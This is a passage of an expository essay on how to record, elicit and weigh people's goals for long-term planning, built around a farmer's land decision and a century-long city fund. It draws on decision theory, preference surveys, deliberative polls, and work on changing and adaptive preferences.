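| Let the fields on a bad lease | 3 | 2 |

Both functions rank the higher offer above the lower one and the bad lease last. They rank farming and selling in opposite orders, with or without the extra £1,000. A single utility function could not reproduce this pattern.

Some philosophers think the small-improvement argument proves less than it seems to. Perhaps Hanna doesn't know enough about farming or property prices to tell which option is better. Or the comparison may be vague, as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate in this way. Chang herself thinks such options are comparable. Suppose the developer lowers the offer by £1,000 at a time until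 it is clearly worse than keeping the farm. Chang's intuition is that such a small change can't make comparable options incomparable, so the original offer must also be comparable to the farm. She describes the two as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Planners don't need to settle this dispute to keep a record, but they should try to rule out ignorance, because a surveyor's report can provide the missing information.

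Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism would explain why such gaps occur. As Spizzirri (2026) presents it in *The Specification Trap*, values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. There are therefore no right weights to find for them, and no utility function can represent human values completely.

The standard reply is that people trade such goods off every day. Hanna has missed birthdays to get the harvest in, and has sold calves to pay for school trips. Such choices show that different values can sometimes be compared. Berlin's view doesn't rule this out, since one option can be clearly better overall even when two values lack a common measure. But the choices don't show that people can always compare, because someone with no preference still has to do something, and an observer will see a choice either way. Some economists define preference as whatever a person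 chooses. This makes completeness true by definition, but then Hanna's "preference" may not correspond to any judgement she has made.

Raz adds that a person may have to refuse certain comparisons to have certain goods at all. People offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month tend to be indignant, partly because companionship involves not putting a price on it. Hanna may be similarly indignant if asked what her promise is worth. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions someone takes part in. A planner who is only recording Hanna's goals can accept that dependence, though it may be a problem for a theory of value.

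Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, measured how common these gaps are. They asked people to compare small gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and let them say when they did not know which they preferred. In the main sample, 39 per cent of people said this at least once, but it happened in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76 per cent said it at least once. Among people who were certain of the probabilities, 36 per cent still reported a gap, so better information would probably not have removed most of them. A farm is much harder to evaluate than a gamble over a few dollars, so these figures probably understate how often someone like Hanna does not know which option she prefers. When people had to choose, they contradicted themselves far more often. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,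 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the comparisons that developers use to train AI systems because they usually force a choice too.

A record with gaps is more accurate, but it is harder to act on. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that orthodox decision theory provides no guidance for people like Hanna, though there are a great many of them. One widely discussed proposal, which *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) attributes to Amartya Sen, is to choose any option that no other available option beats. This rules out the bad lease and the developer's lower offer, and leaves Hanna free to farm or to take the higher offer.

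The proposal can go wrong over a series of choices. Hanna accepts the higher offer, then changes her mind and keeps the farm, which Sen's rule allows. A month later the developer returns with the original, lower offer, and she takes it, which the rule also allows. She has lost £1,000 without choosing something worse than what she had at the time. She could protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. One person could do this from memory, but a fund that outlives its trustees would have to keep records of every option they turned down.

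The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a different puzzle, about gambles. Suppose a coin decides whether Hanna farms or sells. Under plan X, she keeps the farm on heads and sells on tails, with an extra £1,000 either way. Under plan Y, she sells on heads and keeps the farm on tails, with no extra money. X seems obviously better, since it offers the same chances of farming and selling, plus £1,000. Yet on heads she has no preference between the farm plus £1,000 and the sale, and on tails she has none between the sale plus £1,000 and the farm. Hare says she should choose X. If £1,000 always adds 0.1, both utility functions in her set also rank X higher, with an average of 7.1 against 7 on one and 6.1 against 6 on the other.

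### Thresholds and separate objectives

Hanna may be content with any plan that lets her stay in the farmhouse until she dies, gives each grandchild at least £50,000 and keeps her promise, even if it isn't the best option. Her brother's £300,000 is enough. Farming on would not give the grandchildren enough money, and selling to the developer would mean losing the house and breaking her promise.

Thresholds like these are easy to explain and check, which is useful in a charter that strangers will have to apply. They also let Hanna treat the promise as a condition without deciding how much it matters relative to her other goals. But a plan that gives each grandchild £49,999 fails while one that gives £50,000 passes, and £70,000 counts for no more than £50,000. If no plan meets every threshold, Hanna has no guidance about which to give up. Some philosophers defend settling for enough as a virtue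 in itself, while others think it makes sense only as a way to save effort for better uses. Planners can avoid part of this dispute by using the thresholds to rule out some plans and then choosing the best of the rest. Over a century, they would also have to update the thresholds, since £50,000 may buy far less in 2126.

A vector of objectives keeps a separate score for each thing that Hanna cares about. Leaving the promise aside for now, her options might look like this:

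| | Her life on the land | Her grandchildren's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep farming | 10 | 0 |
| Sell to the developer | 0 | 10 |
| Sell to her brother | 4 | 4 |

No option beats another on both objectives, so all three stay on the list. To choose among them, planners often multiply each score by a weight and add the results. If the weights sum to 1, the offer from Hanna's brother always totals 4. The larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the other options always totals 5 or more. This method therefore never selects her brother's offer, even though many people in Hanna's position would accept that compromise.

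The weights fail because an even gamble between the two extremes has an expected score of 5 on each objective, which is better than 4. Someone who only cared about weighted expected scores should therefore prefer a coin toss to the brother's offer. Hanna can reasonably refuse the toss, since she would either lose her farm or leave her grandchildren with nothing. Her overall utility then isn't a weighted sum of these scores, but her preferences can still satisfy all four axioms. Her utility might, for example, equal the lower of the two scores, which is 4 for her brother's offer and 0 for either extreme.

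The result also depends on which objectives are listed. Suppose Hanna adds the promise as an objective, scored 10 if she keeps it and 0 if she breaks it. With weights of 0.2 for the land, 0.4 for the grandchildren and 0.4 for the promise, farming scores 6, the developer 4 and her brother 6.4. The compromise now wins, although the three options haven't changed.

Spizzirri objects that keeping objectives separate only postpones the weighting. Someone must eventually pick an option by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a human to judge each case. This is a serious problem for an automated system that makes thousands of decisions an hour, but less of one for Hanna, who wants to make this decision herself. Postponement can also be an advantage in a long-term plan, because whoever chooses in 2070 will know things that today's planners don't. Today's planners can discard the bad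 lease now and leave the other options open.

### How much more is worth

The scores so far describe a few fixed options. For a long-term plan it also matters how the value of pursuing a goal grows with the resources available. Three simple patterns are linear, logarithmic and bounded growth:

| Units of resources (x) | Linear: x | Logarithmic: log₂ x | Bounded: x/(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
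| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.999 |

Each column has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a column. For a linear goal, every extra unit of resources adds the same value, so twice the resources are worth twice as much. A neighbour of Hanna's who wants to rescue as many hens as possible has a linear goal if the thousandth hen matters as much as the first and costs no more to save. For a logarithmic goal, every doubling of resources adds the same value. Hanna might think that raising a grandchild's income from £20,000 to £40,000 does about as much good as raising it from £40,000 to £80,000. Logarithmic value grows slowly but has no upper limit.

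A goal is satiable if limited resources can almost fully meet it, as a sound roof and a modest pension would meet Hanna's wish to stay in the farmhouse. A goal with bounded value, meaning value that has an upper limit, is satiable only if limited resources can bring its value close to that limit. If the formula were x/(x + 10²⁰), value would be bounded, but for anyone with a few million units it would be almost exactly linear and far below the limit.

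If these numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the patterns also describe attitudes to risk. Offer people with 100 units each a coin toss that will either double their resources or halve them. Someone with the linear goal accepts, because the average outcome is 125 units. Someone with the logarithmic goal is indifferent, and someone with the bounded goal in the table declines, since the average value would fall from 0.990 to 0.988. The linear goal also justifies risking everything on a coin toss that pays slightly more than double. The logarithmic one never justifies any risk of losing everything, because its value falls without limit as resources approach zero. (The same differences affect how easily people can share resources, which is a matter for bargaining.)

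### Recording the reasons

Suppose a wind company now offers to rent the top field for thirty years. Neither Hanna's ranking nor her utility scores include this option. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warned, a list of preferences leaves out the reasons that planners would need to extend it to new options. Hanna might farm on because she loves the work or because she is afraid of what the neighbours would say. Her preferences today would be the same in either case, but if the neighbours moved away, only the fear would disappear.

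One proposal models decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options separately by each of their values. They then commensurate, which means ranking the options as far as they can and leaving gaps where they can't. Finally, they decide based on that ranking. For the wind company's offer, Hanna would ask whether the fields would stay in good condition, whether the rent would help her grandchildren, and whether leasing land outside the family would break her promise. The last answer depends on why her father wanted the promise. If he wanted her brother to be able to farm there one day, a thirty-year lease might be worse than it looks. If he only wanted to keep the land in the family, the lease might be fine.

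*Full-Stack Alignment* calls structured accounts of this kind "thick models of value" and contrasts them with preference orderings and plain text. A text such as "care for the land" is too vague, since both an organic farmer and a solar company could claim to be doing it. A thick model is supposed to distinguish lasting values from fads, addictions and social pressure, represent shared norms as well as private wants, and apply to situations nobody foresaw. One version records what people pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. In the paper's example, people are asked how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. When asked which answer they prefer, they give opposing rankings, and when asked to state their values, they may give slogans such as "pro-life". When asked what they would pay attention to, they name considerations like kindness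 and support, which people on both sides may share.

Thick models preserve far more of what Hanna cares about, but someone has to decide what counts as a value. On one view described in *Full-Stack Alignment*, acquiring wealth doesn't count because it is only a means to other things, though a farmer who rebuilt a bankrupt family business might disagree. *Full-Stack Alignment* also lists problems with thick models, including that they are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations.

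Richer models are also harder to compute with, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible histories of the universe would be very expressive, but it would be impossibly long and of little help with a new choice. Reward and utility functions are popular largely because they are compact. They are also easier to compare across people. A computer can instantly check whether Hanna and her brother rank three offers in the same order, but finding out whether her "care for the land" is the same value as his "good stewardship" takes a long conversation. Whoever interprets that conversation gains some power over the result.

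Planners can use more than one format. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory describes a framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which preferences depend on the properties a person sees in each option, so a model can include both reasons and an ordering. Hanna could use numbers to compare this year's offers and also write down her reasons, so that her grandchildren can work out what the promise requires when someone makes an offer her father never imagined.

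## Finding out what people want

Hanna could write down her own goals in an afternoon. The trustees of the city fund need the goals of several hundred thousand residents, most of whom have never thought about the year 2126. They have four main sources of evidence, each of which depends on an assumption:

| Source | What the trustees observe | What they infer | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
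| Choices in markets and daily life | What people buy, give and do | How people rank the options | People knew their options and took the one they wanted most |
| Stated willingness to pay | Answers about an imagined payment | What an outcome is worth to people | People understood the outcome and would really pay |
| Value surveys | Ratings of general statements | The standards people judge by | People use the words and the scale alike, and the ratings guide their choices |
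| Deliberation by randomly chosen citizens | Answers before and after discussion | What people want once they know more | Good reasons changed their minds, rather than pressure or one-sided information |

### What choices reveal

Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences". If buyers pay £20,000 more for a house that overlooks a park than for the same house without the view, economists infer that the view is worth at least £20,000 to those buyers. The great advantage of this evidence over what people say they want is that people have spent money to act on their preferences. A conservationist who gives a tenth of her income to a land trust probably cares about wild land.

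There is much less evidence of how people value benefits a hundred years away, because nobody can buy a share in the moorland of 2126. A few gifts do look that far ahead, such as Franklin's bequest, which showed some concern for tradesmen he would never meet. But most people can't afford anything similar, and spending reflects how much money people have as well as what they want. A household that gives nothing to the land trust may be poor, or may expect the neighbours to pay for a moor that everyone can enjoy.

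### One behaviour, many goals

We may not be able to tell a person's goals from their choices. Every January Ben gets a £1,000 bonus, which he can spend or put in an account that will pay him £2,000 when he retires. He always spends it. Perhaps he wants a comfortable old age and can't resist temptation. Or perhaps he cares mostly about this year, and spending the bonus is the right choice for him.

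Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity goes very deep. They split a person into a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a decision rule, which turns the scores into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Here are three explanations of Ben:

| Explanation | Score for spending | Score for saving | Decision rule |
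|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to spend and plans well | 2 | 1 | Take the higher score |
| He wants to save and always defeats himself | 1 | 2 | Take the lower score |
| He wants nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | Spend, whatever the scores |

All three predict that Ben spends the bonus. Watching him for longer wouldn't tell us what he wants, even if we learned what he would do in every possible situation, because for any reward function there is some decision rule that produces exactly his behaviour.

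Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Reversing the scores and the rule turns the first explanation into the second and adds almost nothing to the program, so a goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Worse, a realistic account of Ben is probably longer than the silly ones, such as "he wants nothing and just does what he does", because it has to specify how much each bias affects each decision. It would have to include facts like the result of an experiment they mention, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine.

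Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One candidate is that a choice someone regrets soon afterwards was probably a mistake. If Ben is sorry every February, an observer who accepts this assumption will conclude that he wants to save. Asking Ben doesn't get around the theorem, because his answer is also behaviour, and taking it as sincere requires an assumption too.

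The trustees can ignore the strangest explanations for why the city's residents save little, such as that they are trying to ruin themselves, but it is harder to choose between the ordinary ones. Residents may care mostly about the present, which would be a reason to pay the fund out early. Or they may just be bad at saving, in which case they may be grateful for a charter that keeps the money out of their reach.

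### Asking for a price

When there is no market for something, economists often ask people what they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. Suppose the trustees ask some residents whether they would vote to buy a moor if it added £10 a year to every household's tax bill. They ask a second group the same question at £40, and a third at £100. If 70, 50 and 20 per cent say yes, the median household is willing to pay about £40.

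According to Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025), economists think this yes-or-no format gives people a reason to answer honestly if the payment would be compulsory and respondents believe the survey could affect the decision. A tax meets the first condition, but the second is harder to meet when the benefits arrive after every respondent has died. The format also yields little information, because each answer shows only whether the moor is worth more or less than one price to the respondent. The resulting estimates can be unreliable.

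The OECD's review of contingent valuation lists three objections from the economist Jerry Hausman. People say they would pay more than they really would, their answers hardly change with the size of what they are buying, and they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The third objection creates a problem for a long-term fund. A resident might pay £50 to protect the moor but want £2,000 to let someone build on it, so the trustees have to decide whether today's residents are buying the moor or already own it, or whether it belongs to people not yet born. Hausman concluded that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number" and would leave such valuations to experts. Other economists have published detailed replies, and experts would also need some basis for their valuations.

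The best-known evidence that people ignore size comes from a survey about birds. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (2010, first published in 1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay to cover waste-oil ponds so that migrating birds would not die in them. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is about 4 cents per bird in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the third.

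The usual explanation is that people picture one bird soaked in oil and name an amount based on their feelings about it. But the questionnaires also described the birds at risk as a share of the whole population, ranging from far below 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Someone who cares about the survival of the species rather than about each bird could reasonably give the same answer to all three versions. Exxon, whose tanker had spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, held the copyright to the study and stood to gain if courts distrusted such surveys. Many later surveys have found that people would pay more for a larger benefit, though usually much less than in proportion.

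Suppose residents would pay the same for a future of 10 billion people as for one of 1,000 billion. They may have a satiable goal, such as the survival of some flourishing civilisation, in which case the trustees should treat the two futures as nearly equal. Or they may not have taken in the difference between the numbers, in which case the trustees have learned almost nothing from their answers. The trustees can partly distinguish these cases by showing the same people both numbers side by side and asking whether the difference should count. Those who still give equal answers, and can say why, probably do value the two futures about equally.

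### How far goals differ

Value surveys ask about general standards instead of prices. The largest, the World Values Survey, has run repeatedly since 1981 and now covers about a hundred countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarise its results on two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and having a say in decisions.

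Forethought describes a general shift towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends as countries industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy. Whether the trustees can extend this trend to 2126 depends on what caused it, and Forethought offers several possibilities. The trend could be an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars. It could be a product of the modern economy, in which case it might stop or reverse if the economy changed again. Or countries may have converged because similar values make trade easier and war less likely. The convergence is also incomplete. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed the same survey in 2024 and found that countries had grown further apart on some values since 1981, above all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved fastest.

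The psychologist Shalom Schwartz looked for structure within each person's values. He asked people in many countries to rate how important various values were to them, and examined which ratings went together. In his theory, some basic values support each other and others conflict. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of power and achievement, which tend to conflict with benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz regards this pattern as universal. In his view, people's priorities differ, but in any country someone who gives more priority to power will tend to give less to universalism.

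Tzeng and Dignum think the theory is a good place to start, but acknowledge that it may oversimplify people's values and exaggerate how universal they are. Its values are also as vague as Hanna's "care for the land". In Tzeng and Dignum's example, concern for the community leads one person to defend a factory for its jobs and another to oppose it for its pollution. The trustees could find that every resident rates benevolence highly and still not know whether to buy the moor.

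Few large surveys have asked about the long-term future specifically. For *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,619 people in seven countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated twelve statements about future generations on a scale that the researchers scored from 0 to 6, with 3 for "cannot decide". These are the average scores for six of the statements:

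| People living today should… | All seven countries | Japan | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep nature and society clean for future people | 5.21 | 4.68 | 4.87 | 5.39 |
| avoid harming future people | 5.10 | 4.65 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| not cause humanity and civilisation to end | 5.06 | 4.60 | 4.91 | 5.13 |
| make sure future people are at least satisfactorily well off | 4.90 | 4.20 | 4.78 | 5.13 |
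| maximise the total well-being of present and future people | 4.84 | 4.19 | 4.65 | 5.17 |
| make future people as well off as themselves | 4.71 | 3.97 | 4.72 | 5.06 |

Agreement is high in every country surveyed, and highest on avoiding serious damage. Hiromitsu and colleagues found that countries differed more over how to share benefits and burdens between generations, with Japan and France the least enthusiastic. Some of the difference between countries may come from how readily people choose the highest ratings, and the samples from emerging economies were disproportionately young and urban.

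Respondents could also give high scores to conflicting principles, because they didn't have to choose between them. Suppose one charter gives both current and future residents a well-being of 5, while another gives current residents 4 and future residents 12. The principle of equal well-being favours the first charter, and the principle of maximum total well-being favours the second. Americans gave these principles 4.72 and 4.65 respectively, but those scores don't show which charter they would choose.

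People were less receptive to the principles when costs were involved. The researchers asked respondents to imagine that their government had proposed a tax rise to fight climate change, and to select every principle that they found a persuasive reason for it. The most popular, keeping nature and society clean, persuaded only 37 per cent. About 9 per cent found none persuasive, and these people were much more likely to mention tax when they explained their answers (18 per cent, against 3 per cent of the others). Many of them had rated the principles themselves favourably, so they apparently agreed with the aim but objected to the cost.

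Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked 499 Americans how many future generations, of 25 years each, elected officials should "have in mind" when making laws. Answers could range from 0 to 50, and the average was 16 generations, or about 400 years. The researchers also asked people which generations fell inside their own circle of moral concern, and the average cutoff was 28 generations. Another 499 people guessed what other Americans would say, and their average guesses were too low on both questions, at 13 and 21 generations.

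The average of 16 describes few of these people well, since the standard deviation was also about 16. Some evidently think legislators should look one or two generations ahead, and others many centuries. People may also want legislators to consider a generation but give it very little weight. Still, the underestimates matter for planners who rely on residents' impressions of one another. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across eight studies with 6,464 people. Both Democrats and Republicans widely supported institutions to represent and protect future generations, and vastly underestimated how many others did.

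None of this shows what kind of future people would like to live in. The Pew Research Center (2025) came closer when it asked 9,916 American adults, "If you could choose, would you live..." and offered five periods. Forty-five per cent chose the past, including 20 per cent who wanted to go back at least 50 years, and 40 per cent chose the present. Five per cent chose the next 50 years, and 9 per cent (13 per cent of men and 6 per cent of women) chose a later time, according to Pew Research Center's *Black, Hispanic and Asian adults are more likely than White adults*. People can prefer to live in the present and still care what happens later, but these answers suggest that many would need some persuading before they shared the expansionists' excitement.

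Surveys about the far future have mostly been small and unrepresentative, according to *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]*, which also suggests that such futures may be too unfamiliar for the answers to reveal much. In one of these surveys, discussed under *The long term future an attitude survey*, respondents were keener on humanity spreading to other solar systems than on a population of 10 billion rather than 1 billion. They had first read two articles on the subject, and a commenter reasonably objected that this made them less typical of the public.

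Letting people answer in their own words avoids suggesting answers to them, but it doesn't make them think for longer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave. The average answer was 40 words, and the median person finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. The researchers therefore treat the answers as "top of mind" preferences.

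### Giving people time to think

Deliberation is meant to fix this. The organisers pick citizens at random, give them information and time to argue, and ask them the same questions before and after. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies tried this with their customers through deliberative polling, a format the political scientist James Fishkin devised. The participants spent a weekend reading balanced briefing materials, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Across the eight polls, the share willing to pay more on their monthly bills for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent.

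A change of 32 points in one weekend is a reason to be cautious about the trustees' other evidence, because an ordinary survey would have given a badly wrong picture of what informed customers wanted. But the first few polls also showed a change in the other direction, with far fewer people naming renewables as their first choice of energy source after the weekend and far more naming using energy efficiently. They had probably learned what each option cost and could deliver, and their aims (clean, reliable and affordable power) probably changed much less than their ideas about how to achieve them.

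More information doesn't always make people more generous to future generations. Hiromitsu and colleagues cite earlier experiments on public debt, in which people became more inclined to postpone the burden once they saw in concrete terms what they would have to pay. People can also change their answers without learning much. In *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries*, Syropoulos (2025) reports that brief, cheap psychological exercises widened people's moral concern for future generations. If a short exercise can do that, an organiser who runs a weekend-long panel has considerable influence over the result. The trustees could guard against this by letting opponents approve the briefing materials, running several panels with different organisers, and asking everyone again a year later.

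### Disagreeing about facts, or about ends

Suppose the trustees propose buying a marsh to protect the city from floods. Three residents each judge that the purchase is worth making if it brings more than 3 points of benefit. They work out the benefit by multiplying the reduction in the chance of a disastrous flood by how much they would value avoiding one:

| | Expected reduction in flood risk | Value of avoiding a flood | Benefit | Vote |
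|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 50 percentage points | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Ruth | 10 percentage points | 10 | 1 | No |
| Lena | 50 percentage points | 4 | 2 | No |

Ruth and Lena vote the same way for different reasons, which a survey only about the marsh would not show. Ruth wants exactly what Omar wants but doubts that the marsh will provide it, so a convincing hydrologist could change her vote. Lena accepts the hydrology but would rather let the low streets flood and move people uphill, and no report on water levels will make her care more about saving those streets.

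Forethought notes that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. Other disputes remain after the facts are settled. *Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions* argues that supporters of degrowth and of green growth differ partly over what sort of life they want. Degrowth supporters want rewilded land and slow living, while green growth supporters want abundant consumer goods.

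To tell the two apart, the trustees can ask conditional questions. They could ask Ruth how she would vote if she were sure the marsh would halve the risk of flooding. Some people will reject the premise, and others will doubt any fact that threatens a project they like, so the method will misclassify some of them, but it is still much better than asking only about the marsh. A similar question would show whether the households gave expansion into space a 0 because they think it is impossible or because they don't want it.

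## Goals that change, and people not yet born

Even a perfect survey of the city's residents would be out of date long before the fund pays out. Over a hundred years, the residents will change their goals and eventually die, and people the trustees never met will inherit the money and the charter.

### Why goals change

Ana, who campaigns for a tram line to the hospital, could stop wanting it for several reasons. She might learn that electric buses would get old people there sooner. She might grow older and care more about her grandchildren than about transport. After the council refuses for the tenth time, she might decide that trams are ugly anyway. Or the council might build a ring road, and she might buy a car and come to love driving.

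If Ana's goal changed because she learned something about buses, planners can follow the new goal without much worry, because she still judges transport by whether old people can get about. Changes that come with ageing are harder to handle, since Ana at seventy may know nothing relevant that she didn't know at forty. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people give more priority to close relationships. They also cite Ronald Inglehart's argument that people's core values depend on the conditions of their early lives, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. For a hundred-year fund, this replacement probably matters more than ageing.

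When Ana decides that trams are ugly, she resembles the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster studies adaptive preferences, which are preferences that people adjust to what they can get. His shorter essay with the same title, *Sour grapes* (2010), uses them to criticise judging policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the vine, even though he thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them. If people's preferences adapted completely, any plan would satisfy them, so the standard would not help planners choose between plans.

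Planners can't just ignore adaptive preferences, though. A painter who goes blind and comes to love music has adapted too, and nobody should discount her wish for a concert hall. Some philosophers suggest asking whether people approve of a preference once they see where it came from. The painter would, but the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them might not. This test works less well for people who have adapted so thoroughly that they also approve of how they adapted. If residents of a district that has never had a park say they don't care about parks, the trustees could learn more by opening a small one and asking again a year later.

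The ring road changed Ana's goal by changing her life. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, cites evidence that police training makes recruits value conformity more, beyond any tendency of conformists to join the police. A fund that pays for schools, museums and housing for a century will have far more influence than a training course, so its trustees will partly create the goals they are supposed to serve.

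### The young socialist and the middle-aged landowner

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, but in middle age he does ask for her consent.

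Normally someone who has received a promise can release the other person from it. One exception is a smoker who made a friend promise not to hand over any cigarettes and now begs for one. But addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, and we can suppose that the landowner's is clear. Even so, his wife might feel that she would be betraying the young man she married.

Parfit defends her with a view of personal identity on which what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. He compares this to the survival of a nation. Once we know how many of England's people and institutions outlasted the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact about whether the same nation survived. If few connections remain between the socialist and the landowner, the wife can think of her husband as a "later self" who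 cannot cancel a promise she made to someone else. Parfit claims only that his view makes this way of thinking more plausible, not that it follows.

We can test the intuition by reversing the story. Suppose a young reactionary makes his wife promise never to let the peasants have the land, and he becomes a socialist at fifty. Few people would want her to keep that promise. Our sympathy for the wife in Parfit's version may therefore depend a good deal on our approval of the young man's ideals. If so, the example is stronger evidence against giving a person's later goals automatic priority than for giving it to the earlier ones.

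The fund's founders are in the young man's position, and its trustees are in his wife's. But on any view of identity, the residents of 2126 will be different people from the founders, and they will never have agreed to the founders' plan.

### Adding up a person's selves

Pettigrew denies that any one self should decide alone. He proposes that a person choosing between options should score each of them by

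V = Σ wₜUₜ

where Uₜ is the utility that the person's self at time t gives to the outcome, and wₜ is the weight that the chooser gives to that self. In one of his examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She has always scored the conservation job at 6, and would continue to do so if she took it. She has always scored police work at 2, but if she joined the police she would come to score it at 18. If the weights add up to 1 and her future self gets w, police work comes to 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w. She should join the police if w is more than a quarter.

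This calculation requires a common scale for all of Aneri's selves, so the problem of interpersonal comparison arises again within one life.

Choosing how to weight a person's past, present and future selves is harder still. Pettigrew shows that equal weights, though they seem fair, can reward people for giving in. Suppose someone in an oppressive society could become an activist and make it somewhat better. Her past, present and future selves would all score that result at 6. Alternatively, she could learn to like the oppression. Her past and present selves would score that at 2, but equal weights would still favor it if her future self scored it above 14. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that someone in such a case should prefer to change her values when she could have changed the society.

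Pettigrew's remedy is to give a self less weight the further its relevant values are from the chooser's present ones, so a future self's enthusiasm for oppression counts for less the stronger it is. However, the same rule would reduce the weight a slaveholder gives to a future self who has become an abolitionist. Pettigrew also allows the chooser to give no weight to a self whose values are morally abhorrent, but this doesn't solve the problem because the slaveholder doesn't recognise his present values as abhorrent.

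A person's past goals can deserve weight because of the sacrifices she made for them. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine gave up time with her friends to prepare for a life in music, then suddenly lost interest and wanted to study physics. Her years of work helped her get a place at university, so he thinks it reasonable for her to give some weight to her earlier goals. Future residents might similarly have reason to give some weight to the goals of the generations that left the fund alone when they could have spent it.

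Aneri's future self would probably choose different weights from the ones she chooses today. Pettigrew accepts this, because someone who decides for a group has to consider the others' interests but not the weights they would have set. For the fund, this would let the first generation of trustees decide how much everyone after them counts. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew also acknowledges that many people have never set such weights, even for something as ordinary as a pension.

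### A plan that changes what people want

Now give the trustees two plans. Under Plan 1 they spend the money on living standards and leave the residents' goals as they are. Under Plan 2 they pay for a century of space camps, museums and school lessons, then spend the rest on expansion into space, by which time the residents are enthusiasts. On a scale from 0 to 10 that we assume is the same for everyone, the plans score as follows:

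| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by today's goals | 6 | 2 |
| Judged by the goals people will have under that plan | 6 | 9 |
| Judged by the enthusiasts' goals | 3 | 9 |

If the trustees judge by present goals, they choose Plan 1. This protects residents from planners who would rather change them than serve them, but it also protects their prejudices. Suppose most residents despise a minority, and mixed schools would bring up a generation without the prejudice. The schools might score 2 by today's goals and 9 by the children's, the same as the space camps. People sometimes want their goals to change. Pettigrew's Giang, for example, values seriousness but would like to value it a little less. Judging by present goals can therefore support changing some of them, but not where the residents are content with their prejudice.

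If the trustees judge each plan by the goals people will have under it, they choose Plan 2. By that standard, it would be even better to teach everyone to want very little, so that they adapt their goals as the fox did. Children who learn to want only bread and a bench to sit on could be satisfied at 10 for almost no money.

A more cautious rule would accept a plan only if it did better than the other under both today's goals and the later ones. Neither plan passes, because Plan 1 wins by 6 to 2 under today's goals and Plan 2 wins by 9 to 3 under the enthusiasts' later goals. The rule gives no answer unless the trustees treat one plan as the default, and if the default is to carry on as before, the rule blocks the mixed schools.

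The rule can also approve a change that leaves people much worse off. Pettigrew describes a childless person who scores parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. After having a child, they would score parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after, so the rule approves, even though their score for their own life would fall from 120 to 12. Pettigrew's weighted sum avoids this. If the present self has three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 99 and childlessness 120.

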